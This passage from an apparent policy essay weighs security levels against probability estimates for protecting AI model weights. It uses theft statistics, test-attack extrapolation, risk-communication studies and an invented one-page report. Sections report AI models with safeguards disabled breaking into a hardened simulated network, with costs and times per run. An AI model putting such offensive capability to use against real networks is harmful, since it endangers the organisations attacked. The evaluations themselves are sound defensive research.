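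These cases hardly support an estimate of how often developers lose their weights. If ten developers had models worth stealing from 2023 through 2026, two leaks in those 40 developer-years give a rate of 5% a year, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.6% to 18%. The number of developers is a guess, and a company that gives its weights to outside researchers runs a different risk from one that keeps them on its own servers.

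No thefts by states are publicly known. If every theft became public, the upper bound would be about 7.5% a year for each developer (3 ÷ 40). If only one in ten became public, the bound would rise to 0.75 thefts per developer per year. A developer therefore can't take much comfort from this record unless it has reason to believe that someone would have noticed and disclosed any thefts.

### Two curves through the same results

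With so few incidents, a developer might try to extrapolate from its own tests to estimate the chance that a $1 billion operation would succeed. Suppose it pays for 100 operations at $10,000 each, of which two succeed, and 100 at $1 million each, of which ten succeed.

One option is to assume that every tenfold increase in the budget b adds the same number of percentage points. Going from $10,000 to $1 million takes two such increases and adds eight points, so

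P = 2% + 4% × log₁₀(b ÷ $10,000)

Another is to assume that every tenfold increase multiplies the odds of success by the same factor, where the odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The odds are 1 to 49 at $10,000 and 1 to 9 at $1 million, so the factor is √(49 ÷ 9) = 7/3. The result is an S-shaped logistic curve.

| Budget | Equal steps | Logistic curve |
|---|---|---|
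| $10,000 (tested) | 2% | 2% |
| $100,000 | 6% | 4.5% |
| $1 million (tested) | 10% | 10% |
| $10 million | 14% | 21% |
| $100 million | 18% | 38% |
| $1 billion | 22% | 59% |

Both curves fit the tests perfectly, but for a billion-dollar operation the risk is about one in five on one curve and well over half on the other. More tests could show which is closer to the truth. To have an 80% chance of telling the curves apart at the usual 5% significance level, the developer would need about 1,400 operations at $100,000 each ($140 million in total) or about 190 at $10 million each ($1.9 billion).

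Even if the developer knew that the logistic curve had the right shape, the original tests would be consistent with very different rates at $1 billion. True rates of 5% and 7% at the two tested budgets are within the confidence intervals, and a logistic curve through them gives 11% at $1 billion. Rates of 1% and 15% are also within the intervals, and a logistic curve through those gives 93%.

Both curves also assume that the chance of success rises smoothly with the budget. If a larger budget lets the attacker plant an employee or tamper with a chip before delivery, the true curve could stay near 10% up to $10 million and then jump to 90%. Tests at $1 million would not reveal the jump. Without an assumption about the curve's shape, those tests show only that the risk at $1 billion is at least as high as at $1 million.

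*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, gives AI models' success rates on challenges that involve attacking real software and hardware. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, solved 14% of the Easy challenges, 15% of the Medium ones and 17% of the Hard ones. It solved none of the Elite challenges, even though its success rate had not fallen across the first three tiers. Its successor, GPT-6 Astra, solved 63%, 30% and 39% of the challenges in those tiers and also solved no Elite challenge. In this test the attacker stayed the same and the targets got harder, whereas a developer has a fixed target and worries about stronger attackers. In both cases, results in the tested range can be a poor guide to what happens beyond it.

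### How fast AI changes the attacker

AI adds a further problem because an attacker with a given budget may be able to do more each year. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures this by how long a human expert would need to complete the cyber tasks that AI models can do. In November 2025 it estimated that this time was doubling every eight months. In February 2026 it revised the figure to 4.7 months, and two models released afterwards, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, exceeded both trends. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, separately estimated a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024.

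The differences between these estimates compound. Over two years, a doubling time of eight months multiplies task length by 8, 5.7 months by about 19, and 4.7 months by about 34.

AISI's estimates apply to tasks that a model completes 80% of the time with at most 2.5 million tokens, a limit AISI keeps low so that results remain comparable. Only six of the tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so the tests can't show where it would start to fail. The tasks also don't involve defenders. Meserole, of the industry-funded Frontier Model Forum, disputes that there has been a sudden jump. He told Congress that the latest models continue a trend visible for years, and cited a roughly accurate forecast of scores on a software engineering test. But a steady trend with a doubling time of a few months would also make an old security estimate obsolete,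 so his objection matters more for whether people should have been surprised than for how long an estimate lasts.

More computation helps an attacker too. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points, as in the equal-steps curve. For about 8% of the tasks, models succeeded only after the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. AISI suggests that a model with a 5% success rate at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million, or about 5.4 percentage points per doubling.

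That pattern can't continue indefinitely. The average run at the 50-million-token limit cost around $10. If each doubling kept adding 5.4 points, 13 more doublings would bring the success rate to 100%, at about $80,000 per run. But some tasks may be impossible for the model at any budget, so even $80,000 per run may not guarantee success. AISI expects the cost per success (total spending divided by the number of successes) to fall at first as the budget grows, then rise once the extra tokens mostly go to attempts that will fail anyway.

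### What an AI attack costs

The clearest evidence of falling costs comes from December 2026. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke through AISI's hardest simulated network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The network belonged to a fictional company doing sensitive research, and AISI had not planted a route for the attacker to find. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve it.

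Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives the median cost and duration of a successful run:

| Model | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $429 | 42.6 hours |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $168 | 15.4 hours |

The cost fell by 61% from one model to the next, but $168 is far from what a real theft would cost. The models had their safeguards switched off, no human defenders were on duty, and AISI had disabled some of Windows' built-in protection for technical reasons. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* explains that a mistake in the setup also let the models reach internal systems without breaking in first, although they had no login. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned that the results don't prove that AI "can reliably compromise any hardened organization today", according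 to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. But AISI called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling" (The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026)), since larger budgets or human guidance might improve the results. Both cautions are reasonable, because the models can do more than the test showed but would have a harder time getting through a network with people watching it.

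Openly published models cost even less to run. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares the cost of running two models on tasks that both solved every time. Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and the open model DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28, about 45 times less. DeepSeek V4-Pro got less far on a longer simulated attack, so the saving applies only to work it can do. AISI found that the best open models were four to seven months behind the leading closed ones, so an attacker who can't get an unrestricted version of a closed model may not have to wait long for an open one of similar ability.

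All these figures are the costs of test runs. They exclude the cost of finding a way in and of the people who direct an operation. They are also weak evidence of the price of an exploit for software that companies use. The Chrome exploit that XBOW built in six days is better evidence of that price.

AI may also make cheap tests more informative about states. Sulmeyer (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack* that a shortage of human experts has been the main limit on the strategic use of cyberattacks, and that AI will relieve it. If so, a tester with thousands of AI agents could imitate part of what RAND's OC5 attacker does with 1,000 people. The agents would imitate research on software flaws far better than bribery or burglary. States would also have these agents, along with whatever methods they keep secret.

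### What happens to each measure

An estimate of an attacker's costs needs a date because AI could lower them over time. Suppose a theft costs $20 million, with $15 million going to expert labour and $5 million to bribes and equipment. If AI halved the labour cost every eight months and the other costs stayed the same, the total would fall to $12.5 million after eight months and $8.75 million after 16. The second figure is within the $10 million budget of an OC4 operation. The halving is only an assumption, because a model that can do tasks twice as long doesn't necessarily make an attack half as expensive.

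Time ratings shorten too, though some stay valid longer than others. A security team that took 24 hours to notice and expel an intruder would have stopped the median run by GPT-6 Astra but not the median run by GPT-6.2 Astra. A cap on outgoing data holds up better, because a more skilled thief can copy the weights faster only by getting around the cap or compressing the file further.

A single new model can make a test result obsolete. If a company had tested a network like AISI's against GPT-5.6 Sol, it would have recorded no successful attacks, but the next generation of models would have broken in every time. The NCSC now advises organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date.

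The controls required for a given security level can change. If AI enables OC3 attackers to carry out an attack that used to require OC4 capabilities, RAND's method moves the countermeasure from the SL4 list to the SL3 list. A developer that met the old SL3 list could then fall short of SL3 without having changed anything.

The attacker classes also become ambiguous, because RAND defined them by money, people and skill together. A run that costs $168 is well within OC1's budget of $1,000, but OC1 is one person with limited expertise, whom nobody in 2024 expected to take over a hardened network. To resolve this, RAND could keep the budgets, in which case every class becomes more capable and every list has to grow, or it could keep the abilities and lower the budgets and staff numbers.

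### Stable names or movable curves

Supporters of security levels can argue that rapid change is a reason to prefer levels to probabilities. "Thwart cybercrime syndicates" remains a meaningful goal whatever tools the syndicates use, and a committee can revise the list of controls when the tools change. A probability may be out of date before anyone has finished measuring it. If a programme of test attacks took a year, AISI's 4.7-month doubling time would mean that AI models could handle tasks nearly six times as long by the end as at the start. The NCSC's response to the December results was also a list of measures, such as removing unnecessary internet access and installing patches within hours. Haigh said that only the urgency of the advice was new.

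People who prefer curves can reply that a curve is easier to update than a label. If every attack became ten times cheaper, the curve would shift so that a $1 million operation had the chance of success that a $10 million one had before. For the invented systems A and B, ignoring the difference in duration, the risk from a $1 million operation would rise from 2% to 60% for A and from 18% to 25% for B. Both were SL3 before the change, so their labels did not show that A depended much more on attacks staying expensive.

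The argument for curves seems stronger for planning, since a curve shows the developer of system A what to fix before attacks get cheaper. But the update works only if someone already knows the risk at $10 million, where tests are rare and experts disagree. It also assumes that every kind of attack gets cheaper at the same rate, though AI may do little to lower the price of a bribe.

A developer can afford to check its curve more often for some parts of an attack than for others. A hundred runs like those of GPT-6.2 Astra would cost about $17,000 in computation, so a developer with an accurate copy of its network could repeat them for every important new model. But it has no comparably cheap way to find out whether a state could place an agent on its staff.

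## Whether numbers lead to better decisions than levels

A developer that can't tell whether a state could place an agent on its staff still has to decide what to build, what to buy and what to report. Supporters of probabilistic measures expect it to decide better with rough probabilities than with a security level. The most relevant experiments give this view some support, but they tested how people read words and charts rather than how they spend a security budget.

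### How people read "likely"

The definitions of SL1 to SL4 all rest on the phrase "can likely thwart", but official bodies define "likely" differently. According to *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, it means 66–90% to the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), 66–100% to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) and 60–90% to NATO. An SL3 system could therefore lose its weights to up to 34% of million-dollar operations and still meet its definition under the EFSA and IPCC ranges, or up to 40% under NATO's.

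Ordinary readers differ much more. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty*, had 223 volunteers read 13 sentences from an IPCC report. For each sentence, the volunteers estimated the probability the writers had in mind and gave its lowest and highest possible values. "Likely" officially meant more than 66%, but only 7.7% of readers without the definitions gave a range entirely above that. The share was 16.4% among readers who could open a table of definitions at any time. A quarter of the volunteers took "very likely", officially more than 90%, to mean less than 70%. When the sentences contained no numbers, the median estimate was 33% for both "unlikely" and "very unlikely".

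Printing the official range next to the word reduced the share of best estimates outside that range from 53% to 41%, and moved the medians for "unlikely" and "very unlikely" apart, to 24% and 17%. A later survey collected almost 11,000 responses in 17 languages. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) reports that readers in every sample placed the terms closer to 50% than the writers had intended. Such misreadings can make a developer look worse as well as better. If an assessor writes "likely" to mean 95%, for example, readers may think of 70%.

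Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, ran a similar experiment with 924 people and sentences from US intelligence reports. They measured how far each reader's range overlapped with the official one. The overlap averaged 32% for words alone and 66% when the official range appeared in brackets after the word. Giving the official range in a linked table, or in a note that appeared under the mouse pointer, made little difference. In an earlier survey they cite, participants clicked on such a link only one time in eight.

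If RAND defined "likely" in an appendix, most readers would probably never look it up, so the figure would have to appear with the label, as in "SL3 (at most 20% at $1 million)". Professionals might need less help than the public, but Wintle and colleagues note that even trained weather forecasters convert words like "likely" into different numbers in different contexts. EFSA's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* finds that the research literature unanimously criticises using these words without numbers.

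### How people read a five-point scale

*How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) tested matrices modelled on the one in the UK's National Risk Register, which has five bands of likelihood, each about five times as high as the one below, and five categories of impact. In two randomised experiments, 1,426 and 1,273 members of the British public saw two hypothetical flood risks either on a matrix or in a short text. They then answered 18 questions about the sizes of the risks, such as which one a local government had reduced more.

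In the first experiment, people given the standard matrix answered an average of 7.6 questions correctly and people given the text answered 7.2, a difference that was not significant. Those with the matrix did well on easier questions, such as how likely a given risk was (6.8 out of 8). They could find a risk's position on the matrix but had trouble judging how far apart two risks were.

In the second experiment, some participants saw axes labelled 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625 instead of 1 to 5. They scored 10.4 on average, against 7.6 for the others, although the researchers had told both groups that each step meant a fivefold increase. Most of the effect remained when the researchers excluded questions that people could answer by reading the new labels. Sutherland and colleagues accept that a label like 625 could make a rough assessment look precise, but they consider vague words the greater ethical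 risk. They cite intelligence analysts who took "serious possibility" to mean anything from 20% to 80%.

RAND's levels also run from 1 to 5, but the attackers' budget ceilings rise by factors of 10 or 100. A reader could easily assume that the step from SL3 to SL4 is the same size as the step from SL4 to SL5, although the first raises the ceiling by $9 million and the second by $990 million. Naming each level after its budget ceiling might help for the same reason that the label 625 did, but the experiments didn't test this.

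Categories can also distort choices between improvements. *Which risk should I fix?*, a leaflet from the Winton Centre, a Cambridge research centre on risk communication, describes further studies in which people favoured changes that moved a risk into a cell of a different colour. Highly numerate people were the most likely to do so. A security chief might similarly choose a control that raises a system from SL3 to SL4 over one that would prevent more thefts.

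All these studies took the underlying estimates as given. They don't show whether someone with a clear but wrong number decides better than someone with a vague label. To find out, researchers could give security staff the same simulated network and budget, tell half of them the network's security level and the other half a probability range, and count the simulated thefts in each group.

### What a budget decision needs

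In 2002, Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb of the University of Maryland published a model of how much a company should spend on security. If v is the chance of a breach without new spending, S(z) the chance after spending z, and L the loss from a breach, then

net benefit = (v − S(z)) × L − z

The company should keep spending as long as the next dollar reduces the expected loss by more than a dollar. Suppose that a breach would cost $500 million (L), that the chance of a breach is 20% a year without the investment (v), and that investing z a year lowers that chance to S(z) = 20% ÷ (1 + z ÷ $10 million). The best investment is about $21.6 million a year, which cuts the chance of a breach to 6.3%. Spending another $10 million would reduce the expected loss by only $7.6 million.

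Gordon and Loeb showed that for two broad families of curves relating security spending to the chance of a breach, the best investment never exceeds about 37% of the expected loss. Other researchers later constructed curves for which the best investment is higher. In one of the two families, a company should spend little on a system that is almost certain to be breached, because each dollar lowers the chance of a breach so little. In every version, the company needs to know how much the next dollar would lower that chance, and a security level doesn't contain that information.

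### Two controls at the same level

Suppose that a developer's system has a 15% chance of losing its weights to a $1 million operation and a 60% chance of losing them to a $10 million one. The developer expects one $1 million operation a year and one $10 million operation every five years, and counts each theft as a loss of $500 million. Its expected loss per year is

$500 million × (0.15 + 0.2 × 0.60) = $135 million

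For $10 million a year, the developer can either give far fewer employees access to the weights or harden its building against intruders. The table gives its experts' best estimates, with ranges in brackets.

| | Neither control | Fewer staff with access | Hardened building |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of theft, $1 million operation | 15% | 6% (3–9%) | 15% |
| Chance of theft, $10 million operation | 60% | 55% (52–58%) | 40% (30–50%) |
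| Level, if "likely" allows 20% failures | SL3 | SL3 | SL3 |
| Expected loss per year | $135 million | $85 million ($67–103 million) | $115 million ($105–125 million) |

The system is SL3 in every column, so the level can't rank the two controls or even show that either is worth buying, but the ranges can do both. Restricting access leaves an expected loss of at most $103 million, while hardening the building leaves at least $105 million. This comparison didn't require precision from the experts, whose highest estimate of the remaining risk from a $1 million operation is three times their lowest.

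The ranking depends on who attacks. If the developer expected more than three $10 million operations every five years, hardening the building would be the better choice by the best estimates. The forecast of attacks by states is probably the least reliable number in the calculation, but the developer now knows how wrong it would have to be to change the decision.

The $10 million price may also leave out the largest cost. Brundage, an AI policy researcher, argues in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* that security is expensive mainly because measures such as restricting access to weights slow research and products. If delays from the restriction cost the developer more than $30 million a year, hardening the building would again be better.

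A developer could also use a calculation like this to justify doing too little. If it would bear only $50 million of the $500 million loss, restricting access would reduce its expected loss by $5 million a year but cost $10 million, and the developer would buy neither control. A regulator that required a certain security level would take that choice away from the developer, though in this example SL3 would require neither control.

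### Anchoring, gaming and disclosure

People's estimates tend to stay close to a number they have just seen, even an irrelevant one. In a 1974 experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel that stopped at 10 or 65, then asked people what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The median answer was 25% among people who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65. A weak first estimate that a developer's risk is 4% could influence later reviewers in the same way. Wintle and colleagues checked for anchoring and found no significant effect, but their participants were defining familiar words, which is easier than estimating an unknown risk.

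A level gives reviewers no percentage to anchor on, but a reviewer who hears that a system "is SL3" may still look for reasons to agree. With both percentages and levels, it should help if reviewers write down their own judgement before they see the previous one.

Developers may also improve their measured results without improving their security. If a regulator rewards a low success rate in test attacks, a developer can hire weak testers, forbid the most promising routes of attack or repair only the systems under test. Developers can abuse levels too, by installing the weakest version of every control on the list, such as a data cap too high to delay a thief. One advantage of numbers is that a regulator can send its own testers and compare the results, whereas an inspector who only checks that the controls are present would not discover that they don't work.

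The main advantage of levels over numbers is that publishing them reveals less to attackers. Suppose a gang values a model's weights at $20 million and would have to spend $1 million on an attack, so that attacking is profitable on average if the chance of success is above 5%. If the gang guesses 3% and the developer then publishes an estimate of 15%, the gang has a reason to attack. Publishing separate figures for each route would be worse, because the gang could also see which route to try first. A criminal syndicate could still learn from a published "SL2" that the defences aren't designed to stop it. A detailed public list of controls might help an attacker more than either a level or a number. Developers can avoid most of this problem by publishing only the level and giving the numbers to a regulator in confidence.

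### Training, buying and reporting

Whether to train a more capable model is a yes-or-no decision that depends on buildings and hardware ordered years earlier. A security level works well as a minimum requirement for this decision, but not as the only requirement. If theft of the new model would do ten times as much harm as theft of the old one, a developer that accepted a 15% chance of theft before would need to reach 1.5% to keep the expected harm the same. Both figures meet SL3 if "likely" allows 20% failures. The developer should therefore also set a limit on the probability of theft and check that the upper end of its estimated range is below that limit, since it can't take back stolen weights. At present it would struggle to show that it met such a limit, because demonstrating 1.5% would take about 200 independent test operations with no successful theft, but stating the limit as a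 number at least makes the missing evidence obvious.

To choose the next security control, a developer should compare how much each option would change the probability of a successful attack, even if it knows those changes only roughly. A security level is useful for this choice only if the developer must reach it by a deadline.

A regulator needs security claims that it can check and compare across developers. It cannot check a probability on its own, and it can neither check nor compare levels on their own if each developer interprets "likely" differently. A level defined as a range of probabilities for an attack of fixed budget and duration would be more useful, provided the developer also lists its controls and reports how many test attacks succeeded and failed.

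### An illustrative one-page report

One page could serve all these decisions. The following report is an illustration, and every entry in it is invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Level | SL3: at most a 20% chance that one $1 million operation lasting six months obtains the weights |
| Chance of theft, $1 million over six months | 2–18% |
| Chance of theft, $10 million over one year | 30–80% |
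| Test attacks | 30 from an ordinary employee's laptop, five by each of six outside teams; none reached the weights |
| Drills | 20 attempts to copy a dummy file; staff stopped 18 in time |
| Expert judgement | Five experts, who wrote down their estimates separately; the only basis for the $10 million figure |
| Not tested | Bribery, planted employees, tampering by suppliers |
| Expires | 30 June 2027, six months after the last test, or earlier if the network changes substantially |

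Thirty independent failures would support an upper limit of 10% for the $1 million operation, but the report gives 18% because repeated attempts by the same teams could by themselves raise the limit to about 16%, and nobody tested bribery. The range for a $10 million operation is very wide, but even its lower end is above 20%, so the developer can't claim SL4. If the length of cyber tasks that AI models can do keeps doubling every 4.7 months, it will be about 2.4 times as long by the time the report expires. The developer could publish the first and last entries and give the rest to its regulator.
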